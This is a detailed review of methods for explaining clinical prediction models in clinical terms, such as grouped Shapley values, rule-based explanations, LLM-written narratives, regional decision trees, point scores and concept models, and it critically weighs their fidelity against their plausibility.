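When a display lets doctors open a group to see the variables inside it, the variables' values should add up to the group's total. They don't if the totals come from one method and the variables' values from the other. In the example, shock would have a total of 1/2 but contain two variables worth 1/3 each. The Owen value solves this problem. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) explains that the Owen value is calculated like the Shapley value, but uses only orders in which the members of each group follow one another. Four of the six orders qualify in the example. Creatinine comes last in two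 of them and gets 1/2, while lactate and the vasopressor each come last in one and get 1/4. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) shows that the members' Owen values always add up to the group's own Shapley value.

None of these methods determines which variables belong together. Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping them by practical meaning or by correlation, but say there is no gold standard. They also warn that grouping can hide contributions of individual variables that are of interest. Naudot and colleagues point out that scores from different groupings are not comparable. For example, if a software update moved vasopressor dose from "shock" to "treatments", the shock score could fall without any change in the patient.

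### What hospital staff preferred

The best evidence that clinicians want grouped variables comes from the children's hospital in Pittsburgh. Barda and colleagues built five prototype displays for their model predicting death in intensive care, each showing the predicted risk, the Shapley values behind it and the patient's data. Two listed individual variables, and three grouped them by laboratory test or vital sign. Some separated the factors that raised the risk from those that lowered it, and one also sorted them by type of assessment, such as laboratory tests or demographics. The displays gave risk as odds or a percentage, and most showed the contributions as horizontal bars.

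In sessions of about an hour and a half, the nurses and physicians discussed the model, criticized the prototypes and filled in a questionnaire about the design options. All of them preferred grouped variables and risk shown as a percentage. They also wanted to be able to open a group and see its details.

The nurses tended to prefer simple, static displays sorted by type of assessment, while the physicians preferred interactive ones that let them explore the data. Participants who knew more about prediction models wanted to know how the developers had built this one and how it compared with existing scores for children in intensive care.

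The participants wanted to see the underlying numbers as well as the groups. For "Cr change from min > 0.35", they asked for the current creatinine, the minimum and the exact rise, and suggested the simpler wording "Cr has increased since minimum value". They often used graphs of the raw measurements to look for errors and find a patient's usual level. The final design therefore shows group totals first and opens a box with the individual variables when the user points at a group. A table below lists each variable's value and contribution.

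In that table, a reader could find the +0.60 and −0.55 that add up to a creatinine total of +0.05. A nurse who wants a simple static display is less likely to look for them. Barda and colleagues recruited participants through one author's professional contacts and asked what they preferred, but did not report testing whether they noticed opposite effects inside a group. The study doesn't show whether grouping leads to better decisions, which the team examined in a separate laboratory test.

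The prototypes also grouped variables under measurements such as "blood pressure", not under diagnoses such as "septic shock", which are conclusions about the patient. The preference for measurement headings is therefore only weak evidence that clinicians would want diagnostic ones. Some participants did draw such conclusions themselves, for instance by interpreting a set of risk factors as failure of several organs. Leaving that step to clinicians avoids displaying a false diagnosis, but it takes more of their time.

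### Explaining a prediction with separate rules

Gang Luo, a medical informatics researcher at the University of Washington, developed a method that explains a model's prediction with a separate set of rules instead of dividing the prediction up. In *Automatically Explaining Machine Learning Prediction Results on Asthma Hospital Visits* (2020), Luo, Johnson and colleagues applied it to a model that predicts which asthma patients will visit an emergency department or stay in hospital because of asthma in the next year. The model used 142 variables, had an AUROC of 0.859, and flagged the 10% of patients with the highest predicted risk.

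Software finds the rules in past patient records by dividing each numeric variable into ranges, then searching for combinations of up to five conditions that often occurred before a hospital visit. It keeps a combination only if at least half of the patients who met it had a visit in the following year, compared with about 4% of all patients, and if those conditions covered at least 0.2% of the patients who had visits. One resulting rule is that a patient with at least 12 emergency visits and at least 21 different asthma medications in the past year will have an asthma hospital visit in the next.

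The search used the 50 most important variables and produced 559,834 rules. Dropping longer rules that were not much more precise than shorter ones left 132,816. An asthma specialist then marked the values that could plausibly go with a higher risk, and the software deleted every rule that contained any other value, leaving 124,506. The specialist also listed actions for individual conditions, such as finding a primary care doctor for a patient who had no outpatient visits. The manual work took less than a day.

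When the model flags a patient, the display lists the rules the patient meets and the suggested actions. At least one rule applied to 391 of the 436 patients whom the model correctly flagged in 2017, or 89.7%. Luo and colleagues consider this high enough for routine use. But the 89.7% covers only the flagged patients who went on to have a visit, about 23% of all those flagged, and a care manager can't know in advance which patients they are.

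The rules describe past patients accurately, but they don't describe how the model reached its prediction. Luo and colleagues discuss a case they call a paradox, in which two patients meet the same rule but the model correctly predicts a bad outcome for one and a good outcome for the other. The display shows the rule as the reason for the first prediction and shows nothing for the second patient. They explain that the second patient has other characteristics that lower the risk. That may well be true, but then the rule alone can't explain the first prediction. The care manager also needs to know that the first patient lacked those protective characteristics, and the display doesn't show this.

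Based on the published numbers, such mismatches seem common. The rules covered 562 of the 812 patients who had a hospital visit. The model flagged 391 of those 562 and missed the other 171. It missed 376 of the 812 patients overall, so about 45% of those it missed met at least one high-risk rule.

The specialist's check makes the explanations more plausible but can reduce their fidelity. It removed 8,310 rules that had passed the statistical tests but contained a value the specialist did not expect to raise the risk, and the prediction model can still use those values. The rules also cover only reasons for high risk, so they would never show a pattern like the one that made asthma look protective in pneumonia. A hospital that relied on the rules to check its model would therefore miss the patterns that most need checking.

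The number of rules is also a problem. Correctly flagged patients met 974 rules on average, and one met 9,223, although many rules repeated the same conditions. *Ranking Rule-Based Automatic Explanations for Machine Learning Predictions on Asthma Hospital Encounters* (Zhang and Luo, 2021) presents a way to show only the top few rules at another health system, where an average patient had more than 5,000. The ranking favors rules that are precise, cover many patients with bad outcomes, have few conditions, add something new to the rules above them and come with a suggested action. None of these factors measures how closely a rule matches the model's computation.

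The suggested actions also vary in usefulness. Luo and colleagues count nearly every rule as actionable, but one suggested action for a patient from a poor neighborhood is to provide living-wage programs in the area, which a care manager cannot do.

### Explanations written by language models

Developers can also give the Shapley values to a language model and ask it to write the explanation, which can use whatever clinical terms suit the patient, without fixed groups or rules. *Reverse Probing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Hur and colleagues in which explanations in ordinary language worked better than raw SHAP values for clinical decisions. In *NEURON* (2026), such explanations scored 0.807 on criteria meant to reflect human judgement, compared with 0.558 for raw SHAP output. They also covered factors that carried 94% of the total SHAP weight.

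An explanation can mention the right factor and still get its direction wrong. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) found this in explanations of predictions about German loan applicants. Some values that helped the applicant sounded bad, such as a credit history labeled "critical", and language models often described them as harmful. Three such values accounted for 43% of the direction errors in that dataset. Larger models made fewer mistakes. In medicine, a language model explaining the pneumonia model could make the same kind of error by writing that asthma raised the patient's predicted risk when it had lowered it, and most doctors would have no reason to doubt the explanation.

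Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, grouped variables to explain a model that predicts whether a patient with mild memory and thinking problems will develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years. The paper treats each of six groups, including brain scans, spinal fluid tests and cognitive tests, as a single unit. Kamalov hid some test results from the model, had language models explain the predictions, and then restored the results to see what changed.

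One error arose before any language model was involved, when the Shapley calculation gave credit to tests that the prediction model had never received. If a test was missing, the software filled in a value, such as an average, and the calculation credited that value. Missing tests received between 12% and 23% of the total credit, depending on how the software handled missing data. With four of the six groups missing, the share was 28% to 45%. Some of this credit may reflect real information, because the absence of a test can itself be predictive, as with doctors' decisions to order blood tests. But a heading such as "brain scan" would mislead a doctor whose patient never had one.

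The language models also added errors. Of 50 explanations from three small open models, 27 contained wrong directions, according to an annotation that a physician confirmed. An automatic checker found none of these errors. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) uses a similar checker, which extracts each factor's rank, direction and value from the text, compares them with the SHAP table and sends mistakes back for correction. Kamalov's results suggest that this kind of checker can miss a direction implied by a heading or an item's position in a list, because it looks for explicit statements.

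Checking worked much better for advice about which test to order next. The open models' statements about whether a missing test would change the prediction were right in 27% to 41% of cases, because the SHAP table doesn't contain that information. When Kamalov's software ran the prediction model with the missing result restored and sent false statements back, accuracy rose to 69%, and to 99.9% for a stronger commercial model. In practice the hospital doesn't have the missing result, but it could run the model on several possible results and report the range of predictions.

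Fidelity can be much worse if the language model isn't given the Shapley values. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, gave a small language model only the patient's data and the predicted risk of death. Its explanations scored 0.67 out of 1 for plausibility, but their overlap with the prediction model's three most influential variables was only 0.17, on a scale where two lists of three with one item in common score 0.20. A longer procedure that also applied clinical guidelines raised plausibility slightly to 0.70 but lowered overlap to 0.08. The comparison covers only 14 patients, and a stronger language model might do better. Still, a language model given only the data and the risk has to infer from medical knowledge which variables influenced the prediction, and the prediction model may have relied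 on others.

*T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that measures how closely language models' explanations match what experts would look for. It covers seven tasks, including predicting sepsis from hospital records. Experts settled on a list of criteria for each task. One for sepsis is that age over 65 makes rapid worsening and death more likely. A language model splits each explanation into claims, gives 0 to those that the patient's data don't support, and matches the rest to the criteria. Each matched claim scores 1 for full agreement with a criterion, 0.5 for partial agreement and 0 otherwise. The explanation's score is the average over all its claims, including the unsupported ones.

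In one example, two explanations accompany a correct prediction of high sepsis risk. The first includes the patient's age (37) and distressed appearance, and scores low. The second scores high because it includes a temperature of 102°F, a fast heart rate and standard warning criteria for sepsis.

Havaldar and colleagues tested six language models available in January 2026 on 100 cases per task. Scores for sepsis ranged from 0.30 to 0.56, while most scores in cosmology and psychology were above 0.63. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't consistently help. More accurate models didn't consistently give explanations closer to the experts' criteria, so a hospital can't judge a model's explanations by its accuracy. Newer models have since replaced these six and may score higher.

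The criteria may be biased, because another language model drafted them from published research and the experts left about 90% unchanged. People reviewing a ready-made list may accept items they would not have written themselves. The averaging also favors short explanations, since an explanation with a single claim scores 1 if that claim fully matches a criterion, even if the explanation leaves out everything else.

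T-FIX measures plausibility rather than fidelity, because it checks an explanation's claims against the patient's data and the experts' criteria but not against the model's computation. If a pneumonia model treats asthma as protective, an explanation that correctly reports this would lose points for that claim unless an expert had included the pattern in the criteria.

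## Sorting patients into clinical groups and explaining each group

Clinical terms can also be used to group patients instead of variables. Each group then gets its own short explanation of the model, and a doctor reads only the one for their patient's group. This can reduce accuracy, because the division that makes most sense to a doctor often differs from the one that best separates patients who die from those who survive.

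### The cost of a clinical first split

Suppose a decision tree has to divide 1,000 patients, 200 of whom die, with a single yes-or-no test. The test can use either the number of blood samples taken overnight or whether the patient has septic shock. All the numbers are invented.

| First test | Deaths if yes | Deaths if no | Fall in Gini impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or more blood samples overnight | 105 of 300 (35%) | 95 of 700 (13.6%) | 0.0193 |
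| Septic shock | 63 of 150 (42%) | 137 of 850 (16.1%) | 0.0171 |

Tree-building software often compares tests by Gini impurity, which measures how mixed a group's outcomes are. If a share p of the group dies, the impurity is 2p(1 − p). It is 0 when all patients have the same outcome and 0.5 when half of them die. For the 1,000 patients, it is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The blood-sample test splits them into groups with impurities of 0.455 and 0.235. The average, weighted by group size, is 0.3007, which is 0.0193 lower than before the split. Splitting by septic shock instead gives impurities of 0.487 and 0.270 and a weighted average of 0.3029, a fall of 0.0171.

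The software chooses the number of overnight blood samples over septic shock. Septic shock separates the risks more widely, but it picks out only half as many patients. A clinician would probably choose septic shock anyway, because it is an illness, while the number of samples is a proxy for how worried the staff were.

Chance could reverse the small gap between the two tests. If 66 of the patients with septic shock had died instead of 63, with the same 200 deaths overall, the software would have chosen septic shock. At a true death rate of 42%, the number of deaths among 150 patients typically varies by about six from one sample to the next. Near-ties like this make trees unstable, and so do correlated variables that can replace one another.

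A small difference in impurity can still affect accuracy. Used alone, the blood-sample test has an AUROC of 0.64, and septic shock has one of 0.60. This gap shrinks as the tree grows. It disappears if the tree applies both tests to every patient, because either order produces the same four groups. Splitting first on a clinical term therefore reduces accuracy most when the tree is short enough for people to read.

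### A small tree for each group

Short trees usually predict less well than neural networks. *Beyond Sparsity* tried to get the benefits of both by training a network that one small tree could imitate. But *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019) argues that it may be unreasonable to expect a single tree to predict well for all patients, so it uses a separate tree for each group of patients, or region. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, by Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, describes this method in full. The "regularization" in both titles is a penalty added during training that pushes the network toward simpler solutions.

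Clinicians set the regions before training so that each patient belongs to exactly one. During training, software repeatedly fits a decision tree to the network's yes-or-no predictions for the patients in a region, rather than to their actual outcomes. It then prunes branches that don't help the tree match the network's predictions on patients it held back.

The measure of complexity is the average path length, the number of tests between the top of the tree and a prediction, averaged over the region's patients. For example, one published tree predicts mechanical ventilation for patients with low SOFA scores, meaning little organ failure. Of its 8,676 records, 4,523 reach a prediction after one test, 2,296 after two and 1,857 after three, so the average path length is 1.7. Counting all the tests in the tree would penalize a long branch even if few patients reach it. When Wu and colleagues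 tried such a penalty, the networks tended to jump from complex and accurate to simple and inaccurate.

Training minimizes the prediction error plus a multiple of the complexity penalty:

total = prediction error + λ × max(L₁, L₂, …, L_R)

L₁ to L_R are the average path lengths in the R regions, and developers choose the penalty's strength, λ. The penalty depends only on the most complex region. Suppose the average path length is 2 in the low-SOFA region and 6 in the high-SOFA region. If the penalty were the sum, 8, the network could reduce it to 6 by making the same prediction for every low-SOFA patient, which would be useless to their doctors. Because the penalty is the maximum, it stays at 6 until the high-SOFA tree becomes simpler. Wu and colleagues call this an L0 penalty, but in standard notation L0 is the number of non-zero entries in a list and L∞ is the maximum.

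Networks learn through many small changes to their weights, each in a direction that lowers the total. To find that direction, the training procedure needs a penalty that changes smoothly with the weights. Path length doesn't, because a small change in the weights either leaves the tree as it was or suddenly adds or removes a branch. So for each region, a second, much smaller network learns to estimate the path length from the main network's weights. It trains on recent versions of the main network, whose true path lengths the software has computed, and on random blends of those versions. Adding the blends cut the estimator's mean squared error from 0.069 to 0.015. The estimators soon go out of date, so the software retrains them often, for instance every 50 steps.

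Using the maximum could also trap training in a cycle, simplifying one region while another became more complex, then doing the reverse. Wu and colleagues replaced the maximum with SparseMax, a function that turns the path lengths into weights that add up to 1 and gives clearly simpler regions a weight of exactly zero. For path lengths of 3.0, 2.6 and 1.0, the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0, so training simplifies the first two regions together without penalizing the third.

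In an artificial test, the true answer depended on five adjoining rectangles, and each rectangle's part of the data was a region. Wu and colleagues report these results:

| Penalty | Accuracy on test data | Average path length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 17.9 |
| One tree for all the data | 84.5% | 6.3 |
| Sum over regions | 91.7% | 10.1 |
| Most complex region | 93.1% | 8.2 |

The test favors the regional method because the researchers created the data and knew where the boundaries belonged. In a hospital, nobody knows in advance whether the boundaries between the groups doctors use fall where the pattern of risk changes.

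### The critical-care test

The medical test used hourly records of 35 vital signs and laboratory results from 11,786 patients with sepsis in intensive care. The networks predicted treatments, including vasopressors, sedation, mechanical ventilation and dialysis. The team tested the three SOFA regions and five regions based on care units (medical, surgical, trauma, cardiac and cardiac surgery), all suggested by physicians.

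The SOFA regions are less clinical than they sound. Their boundaries lie one standard deviation below and above the average score in the data, so the same patient could fall into a different region at a hospital with sicker patients. In a parallel test on HIV, medical experts suggested boundaries at 200, 300 and 500 immune cells per cubic millimetre of blood, and these boundaries do not depend on the other patients in the data. Vasopressors also add points to the SOFA score, so sorting patients by SOFA partly sorts them by a treatment that the network is supposed to predict.

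Wu and colleagues trained networks three times at each of 20 strengths of each penalty, and plotted AUROC against average path length. For every treatment and both kinds of region, the regional networks clearly beat the alternatives over a range of path lengths. These alternatives included networks with a single-tree penalty and ordinary trees fitted to each region. The single-tree penalty often barely simplified the networks, and in some cases it also made them inaccurate.

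The path lengths in these plots go up to about 14. Wu and colleagues think a person may be able to follow a tree with an average path length of up to 10, but would find one above 20 extremely hard or impossible to understand. In their earlier single-tree experiments, their networks beat networks with standard penalties by 0.05 to 0.15 in AUROC on sepsis and speech data, but at path lengths of 20 to 30, so by that standard these gains have little practical value.

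With a very strong penalty, the regional networks performed about as well as ordinary trees fitted separately to each region, at least on four non-medical datasets. With a penalty that strong, a hospital could instead use the ordinary trees, which can be read directly, so the explanation has perfect fidelity.

In critical care, the regional trees made the same yes-or-no prediction as the network in 90% of cases, a fidelity of 0.90. The single-tree version averaged 0.89 over its five sepsis outcomes, so dividing the patients did not clearly improve fidelity, although the two versions were tested on different networks and some different outcomes.

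Whether 0.90 is good depends on how often the network makes the same prediction. According to the counts printed on the low-SOFA ventilation tree, the network predicted ventilation in 1,197 of 8,676 records. A tree that always predicted no ventilation would therefore agree with the network on 86% of records, and the published tree agrees on 93%. The high-SOFA tree has a single test, of the Glasgow Coma Scale, and reproduces all 11,903 of the network's predictions, whereas always predicting ventilation would match only 71%.

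Software can detect when the network and its tree disagree about a patient, so a display could omit the explanation for that patient. But Wu and colleagues expect the two to disagree in difficult cases, which are probably the cases where a doctor most wants an explanation.

### What one intensivist said about the trees

The intensivist who read nine of the trees approved of the SOFA regions and confirmed that the Glasgow Coma Scale should be a key factor in predicting ventilation. The vasopressor trees made sense to him because they distinguished patients likely to need vasopressors from those who might need something else, such as fluids when urine output is low.

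He asked to see the effect of oxygen higher in a tree, so that he could see more clearly how it influenced ventilation decisions. He also noticed that the sedation and ventilation trees were similar, and suggested forming regions by both SOFA score and ventilation status.

The low-SOFA tree illustrates a good reason to follow that second suggestion. It predicts no ventilation for patients breathing less than about 40% oxygen, and for the remaining patients if their blood oxygen saturation is below about 98%. The network's predictions of ventilation are concentrated among patients with higher saturation who receive almost exactly 40% oxygen. It predicted ventilation in 728 of the 897 records in this group.

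This fits patients who are already on a ventilator better than patients who need one, since low saturation is a reason to start ventilation. Staff commonly set ventilators to 40% oxygen, and ventilation raises saturation. Similarly, a low coma score can be a reason to ventilate a patient, but it can also result from sedation and from the breathing tube, which prevents speech. Because the measurements and the treatment labels are both hourly, the network may partly be detecting ventilation that has already started. If so, the intensivist approved of a medically sensible variable that is partly a proxy for treatment. A doctor needs a readable tree to notice this problem, but can be less inclined to look for it when the tree seems plausible.

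These comments are weak evidence because they come from a single reader, who gave them to the method's developers, and the developers summarized them in a paragraph. They report no test of whether he could use the trees to predict the network's output for new patients, or whether he would have noticed a tree that was wrong. They also did not compare his reaction to the SOFA regions with his reaction to groups chosen by software, so he may have approved of any short tree. An HIV physician could also follow the logic of trees from the other medical test, but that adds only one more reader, and for a different disease. A stronger study would give many clinicians trees for the same network, some with clinical groups and some with groups found by software, and measure how well the clinicians predicted the network's output.

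### Groups that software finds and clinicians revise

Developers can also let software propose groups and have clinicians correct the ones that make no sense. But people who can see the results may, perhaps without meaning to, choose the groups that make those results look best. Lee, Small and colleagues (2016) show how to avoid this in *Discovering Effect Modification in an Observational Study of Surgical Mortality*. They studied the effect of hospital choice, but the same safeguard could apply when explaining a prediction model.

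One study compared 23,715 pairs of older American patients who had the same type of operation. One patient in each pair went to a hospital with superior nursing and the other to an ordinary hospital. To find groups in which the choice of hospital might matter more, software built a decision tree that predicted in which pairs exactly one patient died. The software had no data on which of the two had died, so it could not favor groups in which the hospitals with superior nursing did well.

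The tree first separated patients with heart failure from those without, then divided both groups by type of operation. It also separated emergency from non-emergency patients among those without heart failure who had riskier operations. The evidence in favor of the better-staffed hospitals was strongest for these non-emergency patients, of whom 2.5% died at the better-staffed hospitals and 3.5% at the ordinary ones.

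Some of the groups looked strange. For example, the software put appendix removal among the less risky operations for patients without heart failure, but among the riskier ones for patients with it. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether this was an insight or an accident. They note that a surgeon could regroup the operations, or split categories that are too broad, without weakening the statistical protection against false findings, provided the surgeon didn't know which hospital's patient had died. They kept the software's groups, so the study doesn't show how much a surgeon would change. An equivalent rule for prediction models would let clinicians redraw the groups only if they hadn't seen how well the model performs in each one.

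An earlier analysis of the same hospitals had sorted patients into five levels of predicted risk. Lee and colleagues considered this too limited to guide practice, because patients with very different illnesses can have the same risk and clinicians think in terms of illnesses. The same objection applies to a display that sorts patients only into "high risk" and "low risk".

Describing a group simply usually means leaving some patients out. *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014) measures how many in a study of whether patients with severe sepsis do better in intensive care or on an ordinary ward. A fair comparison needs patients who could plausibly have gone to either. A standard formula based on age, other illnesses, blood lactate and a severity score would have kept 1,399 of the 1,507 patients, but a doctor can't easily tell from the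 formula who they are. The researchers used software to find the ranges of lactate and severity score that covered as many of these patients as possible without including anyone the formula excluded. A severity score from 5 to 29 and a lactate from 1.2 to 5.8 mmol/L covered 1,208 patients. Using ranges on all four variables would have added only six, so most of the loss came from replacing the formula with simple ranges, not from using two variables instead of four.

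Doctors can apply these ranges at the bedside, but the cut-offs came from the data and have no clinical name. The same study examined a group that critical-care researchers had named "cryptic septic shock", in which blood pressure is normal but lactate is at least 4 mmol/L. A named group is easier to recognize, but the name can stay in use after the definition changes. Under the 2016 definition, patients like these don't have septic shock unless they need vasopressors.

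### Newer ways of drawing the boundaries

Much recent work on explaining models by group lets software choose the groups. *Effector* (2024) divides cases so that variables interact only weakly within each group. Without this division, a curve averaged over all patients could hide, for example, that a higher drug dose raises the predicted risk in one group and lowers it in another. *GRANITE* (2026) divides cases to reduce disagreement between explanation methods. Both choose groups based on how the model behaves, so the groups may not mean anything to a doctor.

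*Regional Explanations* (2026) moves further from clinical categories by grouping cases according to how much the prediction error changes when each variable is withheld from the model. Cases in the same group don't need to have similar values. A young trauma patient and an old patient with pneumonia could be grouped together because lactate is important for predicting both outcomes. The paper finds that such groups capture the model's behavior better than groups of similar patients do, but a doctor would struggle to tell which group a new patient belongs to.

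*ReasonX* (2026) instead lets the user define the group. The user enters conditions, such as an age above 80 and a lactate above 2, and the software explains the model's predictions for everyone who meets them. This suits clinical terms with numerical cut-offs. It is harder to use for septic shock, because someone first has to add a variable for whether each patient has received enough fluid.

Other tools combine the two approaches. *Tempo* (2025) proposes groups defined by simple rules, which experts in the field can inspect, edit or replace with their own. Searching many possible groups will find some that look unusual by chance, so Tempo finds and ranks groups in one part of the data and displays their results from another. Its search method comes from *Divisi* (2025), which reports that data scientists still typically build groups from prior knowledge, even though many automatic methods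 exist.

Choosing patient groups from prior knowledge can miss those for which a model works badly. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) searched for such groups in several clinical risk models. Age, sex, blood pressure and Killip class, a bedside grade of heart failure after a heart attack, often helped define them. But most of the groups combined three or more variables, and they changed with the performance measure. Dividing patients by a single clinical term would therefore have missed many of these groups.

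Groups found by software can also be too small to describe reliably. *Contrasting Global and Patient-Specific Regression Models via a Neural Network Representation* (2026) identified two groups, of 30 and 20 patients, for whom a model fitted to all patients seemed not to hold, then looked for clinical features that distinguished them. When so few patients are compared on many features, some differences will appear by chance.

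Researchers can reduce that risk by choosing groups in advance, as in the protocol for *CONTEXT-PCa* (November 2026), a study of AI that detects prostate cancer on MRI scans. The study tests whether clinical information helps the AI more in some groups of patients than in others. The researchers fix all the groups and cut-offs before analyzing the test data. They use established clinical thresholds where these exist, and otherwise divide patients into thirds based on a separate dataset. This prevents them from choosing cut-offs that make the results look better, but they may still miss a group they didn't think to include.

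## Building the model from clinical terms, and the cost in accuracy

Bundling variables and sorting patients both leave a gap between the explanation and what the model computes. Developers can close this gap by building the model only from variables that clinicians find meaningful, in a structure simple enough to read. The model is then its own explanation, so the explanation matches exactly what the model computes. But this restriction may exclude some of the most predictive variables, and the model may make more mistakes without them.

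### Point scores

Hospitals have used such models for decades. CURB-65, for example, gives a pneumonia patient one point each for new confusion, blood urea nitrogen above 7 mmol/L, 30 or more breaths a minute, low blood pressure, and being 65 or older. A score of three or more means the patient should be treated in hospital. A doctor can add up the points without a computer and see which facts produced the score.

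The traditional way to make a score is to fit a logistic regression and round its weights. Suppose the weights for three conditions are 0.88, 0.47 and 0.41. Dividing them by 0.45 gives 1.96, 1.04 and 0.91, which round to 2, 1 and 1 points. Newer programs such as RiskSLIM and FasterRisk search directly for good whole-number weights. Some scores give every condition one point. In noisy data, equal weights tend to predict about as well as finely tuned ones.

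CURB-65 gives 29 breaths a minute the same score as 12, but the loss of accuracy from such thresholds can be small, as it was in the pneumonia model.

*An Easy and Quick Risk-Stratified Early Forewarning Model for Septic Shock* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses ranges in a more elaborate way. Its score was designed to warn of septic shock six hours ahead without waiting for slow laboratory tests. Eight of the ten most important variables were vital signs or arterial blood gases, which a machine in the intensive care unit can measure within 5 to 10 minutes. The score uses seven vital signs and eight blood-gas variables.

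Software divides each variable into ten ranges, then merges neighboring ranges in which shock is about equally common. To get the weight for each remaining range, it divides the percentage of patients without shock who fall in that range by the percentage of patients with shock who do, then takes the natural logarithm. If 10% of patients without shock and 40% of patients with shock fall in a range, its weight is ln(0.10/0.40), or about −1.39. A logistic regression combines the weights into a score from 0 to 100, where a low score means high risk.

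Doctors know all 15 variables, but software sets the limits of their ranges from the data, so the limits can be as odd as any other cut-off it chooses. The score is readable, but it isn't made up of clinical terms.

### Models that predict clinical concepts first

A concept bottleneck model must first predict which concepts are present in an image, then use those concepts to make its final prediction, as MIT's *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* describes. From a chest X-ray, for instance, a network might judge whether there is fluid in the lungs and whether the heart is enlarged. A second, simpler model would then calculate the risk from those answers alone. If the network wrongly reported an enlarged heart, a doctor who noticed could correct that answer and recalculate the risk.

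The second step can't use anything missing from the list of concepts, which can reduce accuracy. But if the first step passes on a probability such as 0.62 instead of yes or no, training can get around this restriction by adjusting the exact number to carry other information from the image. The number would still be labelled "fluid in the lungs", even though it would also reflect that other information.

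Hospital records pose a similar problem to images, because they contain thousands of codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures. In *Human-in-the-Loop Learning of Interpretable and Intuitive Representations*, Lage and Doshi-Velez let a user build concepts from such codes, starting each concept with one or more codes, such as "generalized anxiety" for anxiety. Software then shortlists the codes that would most improve the prediction and proposes the one most similar to those already accepted. The user accepts or rejects it, and the process repeats. A patient has the concept if the total count of its codes in their record passes a threshold. Adding "major depression" to the anxiety concept might improve prediction, but the user should reject it because the concept would no longer mean anxiety.

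Lage and Doshi-Velez tested the method on 9,802 patients with depression from a Boston-area hospital, predicting who would receive an atypical antipsychotic, a newer type of antipsychotic, within a year of their first antidepressant. A simulated user accepted every code belonging to a concept the researchers had defined in advance with a psychiatrist. The resulting model was right for 60.4% of patients, compared with 67.0% for a random forest using all 989 codes. Since half the patients in the test received the drug, guessing would be right 50% of the time. The concept-based model's advantage over guessing was therefore almost 40% smaller than the random forest's.

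A practicing psychiatrist also tried the tool and found most decisions "almost instantaneous". But some codes, such as type 2 diabetes for "overweight", were clearly related to a concept without quite belonging to it. The model from that session includes diabetes codes under "overweight", so it can label a thin patient with diabetes as overweight. It also counts trazodone prescriptions towards "insomnia", although trazodone is an antidepressant as well as a sleeping aid, and all these patients have depression. The model's arithmetic is fully visible, but its headings can mislead in the same way as headings that developers add after training.

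Someone could also exploit this. Zytek and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts reoffending and raises its risk estimate for Black people. A developer could put race into a broad concept called "socioeconomic factors", and the explanation would no longer show the effect of race.

### Rules written jointly with experts

Experts can also contribute whole rules. Nair (2023), in *Co-creating a globally interpretable model with human input*, extends a program that searches for a short list of rules and predicts the outcome for anyone who meets at least one of them. The program minimizes

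errors + c × n × (number of expert rules left out)

where n is the number of patients and c sets how much the experts' rules count. With 1,000 patients and c = 0.05, leaving out an expert's rule costs as much as 50 errors. The program therefore keeps the rule unless dropping it would avoid more than 50 errors. A separate limit on the total number of conditions keeps the list short.

Expert rules help most when data are scarce. Nair first tested the method on finished games of tic-tac-toe, in which eight rules define a win. With 5% of the data, the program typically classified 59% of boards correctly without any rules, but it classified every board correctly when given all eight.

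The test on medical data used 1,783 intensive-care admissions with suspected sepsis and predicted survival at 30 days. The list built with expert input was no less accurate than the list built from data alone, and both usually did better than a random forest with default settings. But the "expert" rules came from earlier research on the order in which doctors should give sepsis drugs, and no clinician took part in the test.

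Familiar variables don't guarantee a sensible rule. One of the resulting lists was right for 82.9% of patients, but its first rule predicts survival for patients who received the antibiotics vancomycin and metronidazole. The data include drugs from the whole stay, and patients who die early have less time to receive both drugs, so the rule may partly reflect that patients had already survived long enough to get them. The second rule predicts survival for patients over 52 who have abnormal lactate and creatinine, are on norepinephrine, a vasopressor, and meet several other conditions. A doctor would understand the terms in this rule but not see why these patients should survive. Nair presents the list only as an illustration and notes that it has no clinical validation.

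### Scoring rules proposed by language models

In January 2026 a system called AgentScore handed the expert's part to a language model. Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, designed it to produce checklists of at most six rules worth one point each. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-5 proposes rules in a fixed format that allows thresholds, ranges, ratios, changes over time and short combinations. It sees the names of the variables and summary statistics, but no individual patient's data.
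2. Ordinary software tests each rule on patient records. It drops rules with an AUROC below 0.60 and rules that pick out nearly the same patients as one already kept. For a single yes-or-no rule, the AUROC is the average of the share of cases it catches and the share of non-cases it correctly leaves out, so 0.60 is a low bar.
3. The language model reviews each surviving rule as a "clinical expert". The instructions ask it to consider whether the direction of risk makes sense, whether the thresholds are reasonable, and whether clinicians could interpret the rule and act on it. It can reject a rule but not change it.
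4. The language model assembles a checklist from the remaining rules and revises it in response to test results. Software chooses the number of points that counts as high risk.

The language-model calls cost about $1.12 per run, and the finished checklist doesn't need a language model. Over eight tasks from American hospital records, the checklist's average AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.68 for FasterRisk and 0.66 for RiskSLIM. Using a language model alone, without testing its rules on data, gave 0.59.

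The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older programs, because Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues allowed them only weights of −1, 0 and +1. This made the scores similar in form, but FasterRisk can normally use larger whole-number weights and might predict better with them.

AgentScore also beat two standard intensive-care scores, SOFA and SAPS-I, at predicting death in a hospital whose data it was not trained on. SAPS-I dates from 1984 and SOFA from 1996, so this is a modest result. An existing program that builds one-point checklists without a language model did slightly better on the same task, with an AUROC of 0.759 against AgentScore's 0.738. In a second test on outside data, predicting deaths from cystic fibrosis in Canada, AgentScore did much better than that program, but its AUROC was only 0.60.

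The language model's approval is weak evidence that a rule is clinically sound. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues tested versions of the system without several of its parts, but never without the plausibility review. They also didn't compare the model's reviews with clinicians' judgments. The same language model proposes and reviews the rules, so it may approve its own mistakes.

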